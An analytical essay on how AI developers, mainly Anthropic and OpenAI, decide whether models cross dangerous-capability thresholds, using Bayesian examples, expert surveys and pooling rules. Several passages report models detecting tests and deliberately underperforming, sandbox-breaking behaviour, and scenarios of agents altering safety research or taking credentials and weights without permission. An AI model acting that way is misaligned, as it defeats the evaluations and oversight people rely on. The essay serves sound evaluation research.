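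This reply is more convincing about false precision than about missing paths. Experts can dispute a number they can see, but writing down numbers won't help them notice a step they all forgot. Real-world evidence won't always settle the matter either. AI models, attackers and defences are all changing at once, so a rise in attacks might have several causes, and for biological weapons everyone hopes there will never be enough attacks to check. A partial remedy is to have people who didn't build the scenario look for ways around it before anyone estimates the steps, and to set the leak term above zero, even though the value would be a guess, because zero is also a guess.

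## Weighing evidence for and against a threshold

Test scores and scenario findings can support different verdicts. Suppose a model scores above the cut-off on three question sets about weapons-related biology, but in a realistic trial, people who use it do hardly any better than people who don't. The assessors' decision about whether the model is above the threshold depends partly on how they combine the four results.

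### Four procedures

| Procedure | Verdict on this model | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on test scores, such as "two of three above the cut-off" | Crossed | Cut-offs with a known connection to the danger | The tests saturate or measure the wrong thing |
| Veto by one decisive test, here the trial | Not crossed | A test that a dangerous model would almost never fail | A flaw in one test decides the verdict |
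| Scored or probabilistic combination | Depends on the numbers | Estimates of how strong each result is and how much the results overlap | Guesses look like measurements |
| Overall expert judgement | Depends on the experts | People who understand the tests and the threat and have no stake in the verdict | Standards shift without anyone noticing |

If a developer commits to a rule before seeing the scores, anyone who knows both can check the verdict. But if the developer later finds a fault in the test, it must either accept a verdict it no longer believes or break the rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, gives an example of this difficulty. On a test of running covert influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful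 manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the campaign's targets were simulated. Both are good reasons to doubt the score, but Anthropic knew about the simulated targets before it ran the test and could have said then that a high score would not settle the matter.

A developer can give one test result a veto, so that it decides the judgment regardless of the other results. When an attack has one indispensable step and the model fails a rule-out test of that step, the threshold can be judged not crossed, whatever else the model can do. A developer can also judge the threshold crossed if the model completes a simulated attack even once. The deciding test needs more scrutiny than any other, because no other result can correct it.

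Combining results into a score or a probability uses all the evidence, including results too weak to decide anything alone. A weighted average has the problems described earlier, such as double counting. A probability has a clearer meaning, but calculating one requires numbers that the tests don't provide.

Experts can allow for things a formula doesn't cover, such as trial participants who never learned to use the model properly. Anthropic relies mainly on expert judgement. Mowshowitz, in his review of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, says the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

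When experts judge each new model against the last, they can miss gains that build up over several models. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic found Opus 5 roughly as capable as a model that had not passed certain thresholds, and concluded that Opus 5 had not passed them either. This is reasonable for a single comparison. But if five successive models are each 10% better than the one before, the fifth is 61% better than the model the series started from, even though no single comparison showed a gain of more than 10%.

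### A Bayesian example

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, and it is easiest to apply with odds. Suppose the assessors think, before any testing, that the model has a 10% chance of being above the threshold, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each of the three question sets favours "above" by 3 to 1, meaning that a model above the threshold is three times as likely to get such a score as a model below it. The trial favours "below" by 5 to 1. If the four results are independent, the assessors multiply:

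1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 1/5 = 0.6

Odds of 0.6 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 37.5%.

Now suppose that the three question sets all measure the same thing, so a model that does well on one is bound to do well on the others. The other two scores add no information, and the assessors should count only one:

1/9 × 3 × 1/5 = 0.067

The probability is now about 6%.

If the developer adds safeguards whenever the probability exceeds 10%, it will add them only in the first case. A 10% limit suits a developer that considers a missed crossing nine times as bad as adding safeguards unnecessarily. The assessors in the two cases agree on every score and on the trial, and differ only in what they assume about how the tests are related. If they never state that assumption, they may not realise that the verdict depended on it.

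In this example the starting probability equals the developer's limit, so the developer would act if the question sets outweighed the trial. To do that, they must together favour "above" by more than 5 to 1, which is about as much evidence as one and a half independent tests would provide. With other starting probabilities, the assumption about independence may not affect the decision. Below about 2%, the developer wouldn't act even if the tests were fully independent, and above about 16%, it would act even if they were identical.

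Real tests usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Tests are independent here if, among models on the same side of the threshold, those that pass one test are no more likely than the rest to pass another. This is rarely true, because some models below the threshold are more capable than others. Suppose 60% of models above the threshold and 20% of those below it pass the first test. Of the models that pass it, 75% of those above and 50% of those below also pass the second. Of the models that pass both, 90% of those above and 80% of those below pass the third. The three passes multiply the odds that a model is above the threshold by 3, 1.5 and 1.125, or about 5.1 in total. The probability that it is above the threshold is then 10.1%, almost exactly at the limit.

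To measure these percentages, assessors would need many models already known to be above or below the threshold, which they don't have for most dangerous capabilities. They can still try several plausible values. If the verdict is the same for all of them, the dependence doesn't matter. If the verdict changes, they need a different kind of test, because a fourth question set on the same subject would barely change the odds.

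The trial's ratio of 5 to 1 also needs justification, because finding no effect is weak evidence if the trial would probably have missed a real one. The 153-person laboratory trial described earlier had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it had about a 64% chance of missing one. If such a trial correctly finds nothing 95% of the time when there is no effect, a null result favours "no effect" over "doubling" by only 0.95 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.5 to 1. Using 1.5 instead of 5 raises the first answer in the example from 37.5% to 67% and the second from 6% to 18%, and the developer would act in both cases.

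### Errors that several results share

Tests on different subjects can be wrong for the same reason, for example because a model recognises tests and holds back. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 stated more often than other recent Claude models that they might be in a test. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. If a model holds back on every test that looks like an assessment of weapons skills, five low scores are hardly better evidence than one. High scores are less vulnerable to this error, though a model may get them by memorising the answers.

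The biology results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra show how hard it is to identify such an error. According to Mowshowitz, who reviewed its system card, scores fell slightly on some of OpenAI's own tests and rose slightly on the more demanding ones. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Two leading experts considered the model weak at devising threats. Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that the model detected it was being tested and performed below its ability. But the evaluators may have tested different skills, and a model can improve at one while getting worse at another.

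Even a modest chance that the model held back considerably weakens a reassuring result. Suppose 75% of models below the threshold and 15% of those above it do badly in an expert trial, so a bad result favours "below" by 5 to 1. If there is also a 30% chance that either kind of model holds back and does badly regardless of its ability, a bad result occurs for 82.5% of models below the threshold and 40.5% of those above it. It then favours "below" by only about 2 to 1. In the Bayesian example, this would raise the lower answer from 6% to 14%.

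Independent testing can help catch shared errors, but only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different result. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that external testing was consistent with its verdict that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold. METR (2026), which assessed the model before release, had access for 10 business days and based its capability testing on five tasks. It says it was collecting evidence about AI research, not verifying compliance with any specific threshold. Findings consistent with Anthropic's verdict could be just as likely if the model had crossed the threshold, in which case they would not change the odds that it had. To show that METR's findings support its verdict, Anthropic would have to explain how they would have differed if the model had crossed the threshold.

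### Anthropic's CB-2 verdicts

Anthropic relies on overall judgement to decide whether a model has reached CB-2, its threshold for replacing the scarce specialists needed to develop novel weapons, but the process also includes something close to a veto. Between September and November 2026, the company judged Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 to be below the threshold, despite some evidence in each case that the model had reached it.

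#### The evidence on Mythos 5.1

Mythos 5.1 met Anthropic's standards for notable performance on both automated tests that the company links to CB-2. On a task that involved analysing and designing biological sequences, its average scores were higher than those of at least three-quarters of the 57 people who had attempted it. Anthropic considers the automated tests necessary but not sufficient for a verdict, so it also asked experts to work with the model and rate it.

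In one exercise, experts developed attack scenarios with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated its help 0. No expert gave a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. The experts rated most of the resulting scenarios largely feasible. But when a group of Anthropic's science fellows tried a similar exercise, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

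In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Independent experts graded the plans and gave the specialist teams slightly higher scores, but they could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The strongest generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agrees.

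This seems to be weak evidence for substitution. If luck alone decided the ranking of five teams, at least one generalist team would finish above a specialist team nine times out of ten. The same would often happen if the specialists had a moderate advantage, so the exercise can't distinguish well between a small gap and none. Every team also had the model, so the similar scores could mean that the model supplied the missing expertise or that the task needed little of it. A group of specialists working without the model would have helped to separate these explanations. It would also have come closer to testing whether a team with the model can do without the specialist, which is the question for CB-2.

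#### The disqualifying weaknesses

Anthropic based its verdict on four weaknesses it considered disqualifying. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers found novel. It tended to extend whatever plan the user proposed and to play down obstacles until someone challenged it. It sometimes misreported the conclusions of published research. It also gave confident estimates and plans that ignored practical limits, such as the number of staff available.

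When assessors treat a weakness as disqualifying, it overrides the other results, for the same reason that they take the lowest score when an attack requires every step. This reasoning holds only if the rest of the team can't supply what the model lacks. The team in Anthropic's definition includes recent PhD graduates. If they can catch the model's mistakes, its poor estimates will slow them down but may not stop them. A shortage of new ideas is a more serious obstacle if the team is short of them too.

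Some findings support Anthropic's position on this point. Users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Better prompting and software reduced some failures, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remained despite persistent effort.

Another reason to give the weaknesses less weight is that the experts generally worked with an earlier version of the model without safeguards, in which Anthropic suspects the weaknesses are somewhat more pronounced. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence, though it readily observed similar weaknesses in the final model. Because several exercises used the same version, their agreement about its faults is weaker evidence than the same number of independent exercises would provide.

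#### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses. The word "several" leaves open whether Opus 5.5 had improved on the others.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran two more team exercises, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the system card:

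| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the submissions without the model | 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5 |
| Highest feasibility score of any report to date | 3 out of 10 |
| Participants who said the task was impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 for the virus scenario and 14 of 16 for the rare-earth scenario |

If a working day is eight hours, the teams had two days, so by the graders' estimate the same work would have taken about seven and a half times as long without the model. Nobody timed a team without the model to check this. The estimate is also evidence of acceleration, which the current CB-2 definition leaves out. A skilled team that works several times faster still needs its specialist if the specialist contributes something the model can't.

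The participants' statements have a similar weakness because they refer to the 16-hour limit. Someone who could do the work alone in 15 days could truthfully say that finishing in 16 hours would be impossible, even if the model had not replaced anybody's expertise.

The feasibility score is more relevant to CB-2, because a specialist's advice is valuable partly for making a plan workable. Anthropic also reported that the model still had subtle but pervasive failures of judgement, such as overestimating the novelty of small variations on existing work. However, teams also had significant operational problems with particular products and tools. These problems did not necessarily reflect the model's ability, so better software might improve the results without any change to the model.

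The wording of the threshold determines which of these results count. If CB-2 still referred to significant help, the 15 working days would be strong evidence that the model had crossed it. When Anthropic changed the definition, Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that only the ability to replace specialists would still count. He also noted that Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in that model's system card.

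#### What would have changed the verdict?

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but he asks how much higher the numbers would have to be to reverse the verdict. A reader can't tell whether a feasibility score of 5 would have been enough, or whether Anthropic would have reconsidered at 30 or 100 working days. He also doubts that the method will predict a sudden jump in ability, since each assessment so far has found a modest improvement on the last.

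Anthropic's general objection to fixed tests is a partial answer, especially since no single score captures all the evidence from a team exercise. The objection is fair against a rule that would trigger the threshold automatically. But Anthropic could name in advance a pattern of results that would make it reconsider, and still explain afterwards why an unexpected result should or shouldn't count. For example, it could say it would reconsider if generalist teams scored at least 7 out of 10 on feasibility and specialists found no serious errors in their plans.

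The list of disqualifying weaknesses partly serves this purpose, because Anthropic can check whether the next model still has them. Mythos 5.1 still had two of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5, and Anthropic then added two more that its testing had revealed. Both additions may be correct, but if assessors can always add weaknesses after seeing the results, a model could overcome every weakness on the original list and remain below the threshold.

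### Precautionary verdicts

A developer that can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold may act as if it has. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined that the model had crossed the relevant weapons threshold. It explained that it had clearly ruled this out for earlier models but could no longer do so.

This kind of verdict sets a lower standard of proof for "crossed". In the Bayesian example with independent tests, the chance that the model is above the threshold is 37.5%. A developer that acts when this chance exceeds 10% should treat the threshold as crossed, even though the model is probably below it. A reader who sees only "crossed" may think the developer has proof that the model is above the threshold.

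A single document can mix a judgment that a model has a capability with a precautionary assumption that it does. In the executive summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons. In the detailed section, Anthropic says only that the model "may cross" the threshold, and that it has conservatively treated earlier models as having these capabilities because the question is hard to answer with full confidence.

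Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, the higher threshold, but it gave both models wider biology safeguards than it had given weaker models. It later applied the same safeguards to Opus 5.5. Anthropic therefore expressed its caution about CB-2 only through safeguards, whereas it used the label to express caution about CB-1. An outsider who compared only the labels would miss how concerned Anthropic was about CB-2.

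If developers act early, protections can start before the argument about the evidence is settled, but some of the burden falls on legitimate users. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a less capable model.

Precaution can also reduce the incentive to find out what a model can do. Anthropic says that when it already has the necessary safeguards, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. This saves effort on a question whose answer wouldn't change the protections. But the developer still needs the answer to judge how much harm could result if someone stole the model or bypassed its filters.

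### Two verdicts on AI research

OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, rather than treating the model as High only as a precaution. It also determined that a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, does not meet the threshold. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, High meant that a model helped each researcher roughly as much as a capable mid-career engineer working as their assistant would.

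Mowshowitz lists the five tests that OpenAI used, two in what the company calls the initial stage and three in the secondary stage. In one initial test, the model has to find out why real OpenAI experiments failed, and in the other it has to write programs that run faster on an OpenAI chip. The secondary tests cover training a small language model more quickly, improving a model that others have already trained, and competing on machine learning problems. The stage names suggest that OpenAI uses the initial tests as a screen and the secondary tests to examine a model more closely.

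The verdict depends on how much these tests show about real research. All five have clear goals and results a computer can measure, but a researcher also has to decide which problems are worth solving. Mowshowitz was struck by a large jump on the training-speed test. He thinks the five tests don't give a full picture on their own but are good enough when combined with experience using the model inside the company.

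Astra and Sol had very similar scores on OpenAI's general index of capabilities, but several other tests showed substantial differences between them. From the index alone, OpenAI would have had little reason to put the two models on opposite sides of the threshold. Tests of specific research tasks were more useful because the threshold concerns AI research, not general ability.

OpenAI also described scenarios, but used them to explain its safeguards. In one, a model alters the results of safety research, and the errors survive review and affect later models. In another, research agents obtain credentials or copies of model weights without permission. The company uses the tests to help establish whether the model has the research skills, and the scenarios to help decide what to protect and which actions to monitor.

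Anthropic reached the opposite verdict on Mythos 5.2 with a different threshold, which a model can reach by doubling the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that the company estimated an acceleration of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. The threshold is not crossed if the developer goes by the best estimate, because 1.88 is less than 2, but it should be treated as crossed if the developer has to rule out a crossing, because nearly a third of the results were at or above 2.

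These 32 results don't amount to a 32% probability of a crossing. The threshold also requires automation to be a substantial cause of the acceleration, which would lower the probability. But it covers acceleration that Anthropic expects and has not yet observed, which would raise it. Mowshowitz argues that the company could not confidently deny a doubling and should have treated the threshold as reached. He also cites a METR estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, though that estimate was for a later internal model.

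The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated the filing for its planned share sale to say it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card and the filing can both be right, since the system card concerns the effect of the released model and the filing concerns the company's future. But someone who read only the system card would have concluded that the threshold had not been crossed.

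The two companies asked different questions and required different evidence, so their verdicts don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is much better at AI research than Mythos 5.2. On Epoch AI's general index, GPT-6.2 Astra is about level with Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2.

### Netting capability against safeguards and benefits

Assessors may weigh evidence that a model can do something dangerous against evidence that it can't. This is a normal part of judging whether the model has that capability, as long as they give each result an appropriate weight. They may also weigh the model's dangerous capability against its safeguards or benefits. This can look like the same procedure, but it helps them judge the overall risk, not what the model can do.

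Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. If assessors counted those safeguards as reducing the model's capability, they might find Mythos dangerous and Fable harmless, even though someone who stole the weights would get the same model in either case.

A netted verdict, which subtracts the effect of the filters, would also change whenever the company adjusted them. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If that is correct, the newly permitted requests are mostly harmless, but if it is wrong, some of them are dangerous. To judge how much this matters, an outsider needs to know what the model could do without the filters,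 which a netted verdict would not show.

Suppose a model would enable 10 extra attacks a year without safeguards, and its safeguards stop 95% of them, leaving 0.5. Another model would enable one extra attack a year without safeguards, and its safeguards stop half, which also leaves 0.5. The remaining risk is the same, but if both sets of safeguards fail, the first model is ten times as dangerous. A developer that recorded only the remaining risk would have no reason to guard the first model's weights more closely or test its filters more often.

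Defensive benefits raise a similar problem, especially in cybersecurity, where finding a flaw helps both defenders and attackers. An engineer at Mozilla said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities when the company scanned Firefox. This helps Mozilla repair the flaws, but it is also evidence of an ability that an attacker could use on software whose owners are slower to make repairs.

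If a model enabled 12 extra attacks a year and helped defenders prevent 15, there would be three fewer attacks overall. That might justify releasing the model, but not concluding that it has no dangerous cyber capability, because the harm depends on how attackers use it and the benefit on how defenders do. If attackers obtained the model before defenders had patched their systems, the extra attacks could come long before the benefits. The victims might also be small organisations that had never used the model to check their software.

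Developers can avoid the confusion by first judging the model's capabilities without safeguards, then estimating how much the safeguards reduce the risk, and only then weighing the remaining risk against the benefits. A company might still release a highly capable model. But if a safeguard later failed, or the benefits turned out smaller than expected, it could revise that part of the assessment without reassessing the model's capabilities.

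## How one summary verdict can hide disagreement

An assessment usually draws on several people's opinions, and a developer can write "threshold not crossed" whether every expert is almost certain of it or a quarter of them think the opposite. Anthropic's February 2026 verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 is an unusually well-documented example, because METR later saw the survey questions behind it and learned how some of the answers had changed.

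### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 fell short of the company's threshold at the time for automating entry-level research. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The least concerning answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Eleven people chose it and five gave a different answer.

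Anthropic then asked those five what they had meant. It concluded that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, rated the model's abilities lower. Anthropic wrote in its Risk Report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold as defined.

That sentence was inaccurate. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true, but that is Anthropic's interpretation and not the employee's answer. METR suggested saying instead that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. It expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it dropped this objection from its updated review.

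Anthropic disclosed the five original answers in the model's system card, but someone who read only the sentence in the Risk Report would have thought that 16 people had agreed from the start.

### METR's objections to the survey

METR considered the answer options a significant problem because "under 50%" could mean anything from 0% to 49%. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 45%, the survey would have recorded a unanimous "unlikely". If 12 had put it at 1% and four at 60%, the survey would have recorded a split, even though the average estimate would have been much lower, at about 16%. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

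It also doubted that staff can judge how AI affects their work, because of a 2025 trial whose abstract is reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR had 16 experienced software developers complete 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection. The developers thought afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with it. The tools were much weaker than today's, so the trial is poor evidence about how much AI helps now, but it does show that people can be wrong even about the direction of the effect.

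That mistake would have made Anthropic's staff overrate the model, so it doesn't undermine a reassuring result, but underrating the model could. Staff were estimating what Opus 4.6 might do after three months of better tools, and METR was especially sceptical that people can estimate this for a model they have barely used. Someone who had not yet found the best way to use Opus 4.6 would probably underrate it.

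METR rated the remaining problems with the survey as minor. The survey's title included the name of the safety level it was meant to rule in or out, and the introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs to that decision. A label on the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording might have nudged people towards answers that made the model look less capable.

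The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, as many as 17% of the staff could plausibly disagree. With that much disagreement, a random sample of 16 would still include no dissenters about 5% of the time.

Following up with only one side can bias a result even when every correction is right. Suppose two of the five worried employees misread the question and wouldn't have been worried if they had understood it, while two of the other 11 misread it and would have been. If Anthropic contacted everyone, two people would leave the worried group and two would join it, so the total would stay at five. If it contacted only the worried employees, the total would fall to three. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

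Even a perfect survey on this question would have left a gap in the argument. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR pointed out that progress could accelerate enormously without full automation, for example if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. METR recorded its view on this step as "uncertain".

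METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Someone who read only that METR agreed would miss its finding that Anthropic's published evidence did not justify the conclusion.

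### When a quarter of the staff say yes

Anthropic had used a more explicit rule for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. The model would count as below the threshold if most of the employees surveyed thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the model could satisfy this rule and still have a large chance of having crossed the threshold. He argued that if a quarter of the staff thought the model could do the job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could.

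Greenblatt still thought Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold. He relied partly on evidence from outside the system card, as METR did in the later case, including METR's measurements of the length of tasks a model can complete. But his objection applies more strongly to Opus 4.6, since five out of 16 is nearly a third. Under the Opus 4.5 rule, those first answers would have passed by 11 to five without follow-up.

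The productivity half of the rule is just as sensitive to how the answers are combined. Anthropic has reported a survey of heavy users in which the median self-reported speed-up was twofold and the mean was more than threefold. Averaging the answers would put the result above a limit of three, while a majority vote would put it below.

Whether a minority of yes votes is worrying depends on the mistakes people tend to make. Suppose each employee has a 70% chance of being right, whether or not the model has crossed the threshold. If their errors are independent, 12 no votes and four yes votes favour "not crossed" by about 880 to 1.

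Suppose hardly anyone mistakes a weak model for a replacement researcher, so 2% say yes when the model is below the threshold. When it is above, only 40% say yes, because most people haven't yet worked out how to get a researcher's work out of it. The same 12 noes and four yeses are then about 440 times as likely if the model has crossed the threshold as if it hasn't.

Both ratios are far too extreme, because colleagues talk to each other and share blind spots. But identical votes can still support opposite conclusions. Greenblatt's view makes most sense in the second case, where the people who say yes have seen the model do something the others haven't seen. The first case is closer to the truth if every company has a few enthusiasts who overrate each new model. To find out which case applies, the developer has to ask the four people what they saw.

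### Four ways to combine the same opinions

Percentages contain more information than votes, but the developer still has to choose a rule for combining them. On the panel, 12 experts put the chance that a model is above a threshold at 1% and four put it at 60%. As in the earlier Bayesian example, the developer adds safeguards if the chance exceeds 10%.

| Rule | Result | Adds safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
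| Majority vote on whether a crossing is likely | No, by 12 to 4 | No |
| Median | 1% | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | About 3% | No |
| Arithmetic mean | About 16% | Yes |

To calculate the geometric mean, the developer converts each percentage to odds, so 1% becomes 1 to 99 and 60% becomes 3 to 2. It then multiplies the 16 odds and takes the sixteenth root, which gives odds of about 0.035 to 1, or a probability of 3.4%.

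A majority vote is reasonable when the experts are equally well informed, make independent errors, and consider a wrong yes as bad as a wrong no. The last condition rarely holds when developers are trying to rule out a danger. If the developer will accept at most a 10% chance that the model has crossed the danger threshold, an expert who puts the chance at 40% should want safeguards, but would vote no when asked whether the model has probably crossed it.

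The median is useful when a few answers may be careless, confused or strategic. Someone who types 60 instead of 6 will barely affect it. But it doesn't reflect how worried the minority is. Seven of the 16 experts could be 99% sure that the model was above the threshold, and the median would still be 1%.

The arithmetic mean makes sense when one group has probably understood something that the other has missed, and nobody can tell which group. It's equivalent to picking one of the 16 experts at random and adopting their view, with a one-in-four chance of getting 60% and a three-in-four chance of getting 1%, which averages 15.75%. This rule is cautious because a few high estimates can raise the result a lot, and making the low estimates even lower barely changes it. If the 12 sceptics changed their answer from 1% to 0.1%, the mean would fall only to about 15%.

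The geometric mean would fall from 3.4% to 0.6%, because it treats the difference between 1% and 0.1% as a real difference in the strength of the evidence. This is appropriate if all the experts have seen the same evidence and differ only in how they weigh it. A new test that triples every expert's odds also triples the pooled odds, so it doesn't matter whether the experts see the test before or after the developer combines their views. However, a single answer of 0% makes the result zero, whatever the other experts think, so someone has to exclude or adjust such answers.

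None of these rules works well when the experts hold different evidence. Suppose two experts both start from a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. One sees a laboratory result that triples the odds, and the other sees an independent cyber result that also triples them. Each now estimates 25%, and every rule in the table gives 25% or a "no". But someone who had seen both results would multiply the odds by nine and estimate 50%. Combining estimates can't replace sharing the reasons behind them, which is why the structured method described earlier for scenario models has experts discuss their first estimates before making final ones.

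### Agreement on the reasons without agreement on the verdict

A panel can also reach different verdicts depending on whether its members vote on the conclusion or on the reasons for it. Suppose three assessors are deciding whether a model removes the obstacle that prevents most novices from building a weapon. They agree that it does only if the model can do a certain laboratory step and if that step is the real obstacle.

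| | The model can do the step | The step is the real obstacle | The model removes the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessor B | Yes | No | No |
| Assessor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel accepts both premises by two votes to one but rejects, by the same margin, the conclusion that follows from them, even though each assessor's own votes are consistent. Legal scholars found this pattern in courts with several judges and named it the doctrinal paradox.

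In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that give every group member equal influence and settle each statement by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that statement. No such procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements for every combination of consistent individual views. The group has to give up one of these conditions, for example by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion, or by voting only on the conclusion.

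Voting on each premise is attractive when the assessors have different expertise. A virologist may be best placed to judge whether the model can do the step, and someone who has studied past weapons programmes may know more about whether that step was the obstacle. Voting this way also gives the developer a verdict that follows from the reasons stated for it. But the panel may announce a conclusion that few of its members believe. If there are three assessors and three necessary premises, each assessor could reject a different one. Every premise would then pass by two votes to one, and the panel would declare the obstacle removed although all three members thought it wasn't.

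When a model can cross a threshold in more than one way, a panel can reject each way even though most of its members think the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's current AI research threshold, for instance, covers both replacing researchers and doubling the pace of progress. If one assessor thinks a model can replace the researchers, another thinks it has doubled the pace, and a third thinks it has done neither, votes on the two routes would each fail by two to one. The developer could then report that the panel had rejected both, even though two of the three assessors believed the model had crossed the threshold.

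Using percentages avoids the outright contradiction, but the group must still choose whether to average the assessors' conclusions or their premises. Suppose assessor A gives each premise in the table a 90% chance, B gives the first 90% and the second 10%, and C does the reverse. If each treats the premises as independent, their answers for the conclusion are 81%, 9% and 9%, which average 33%. Averaging the premises first gives about 63% for each, and multiplying those averages gives 40%. A developer that acts at 35% would add safeguards if it averaged the premises, but not if it averaged the conclusions.

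In both versions of the example, B and C support the same verdict for incompatible reasons. B thinks the model can do the tested step but that this step isn't the real obstacle, so the developer should find and test the real one. C would want a better test of the same step. If the developer publishes only "not crossed, by two votes to one", readers will think B and C agree, and they won't know which test to run next.

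### The case for a single verdict

A developer still has to decide whether to release the model and whether to turn on a filter. The security team can't tell what to do from a list of 16 opinions, and readers outside the company are less able to resolve the disagreement because they know less about the model. A single verdict also makes one person responsible for the outcome. If the company published only the range of views, it could later point to whichever one turned out to be right.

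Follow-up conversations can also make that verdict more accurate. An employee might misread a question about replacing a researcher as one about doing most of a researcher's coding, and answer yes. That answer should not count as a vote for "crossed." If Anthropic's account is right, some of the five worried employees made this kind of error. No pooling rule can correct it, because every rule depends on people having answered the same question.

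These are good arguments for reaching one answer and for talking to dissenters, but a developer can accept them without describing the answer as unanimous. Anthropic could have sent all 16 people the same neutral request for clarification and then let them answer again in private. It would have reached the same verdict, with a better idea of how much confidence that verdict deserved.

The best next step may also differ between two panels that reach the same verdict. If all 16 experts say 1%, another test is unlikely to change the decision. If 12 say 1% and four say 60%, a test that showed which group was right could easily change it, so the developer has much more reason to pay for it. Greenblatt has suggested that a company could reasonably admit that evaluating capabilities well is too hard, make its best guess and say that it offers little assurance. The best guess would still give staff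 one answer to act on.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR and Anthropic had very similar measurements but seemed to disagree about whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, one of the conditions for the company's AI research threshold. Much of the disagreement was about what the threshold required, and part of it had already appeared within Anthropic's own assessment in August.

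#### Two versions of the August verdict

Anthropic publicly stated in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, that it hadn't reached the threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes its statement that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

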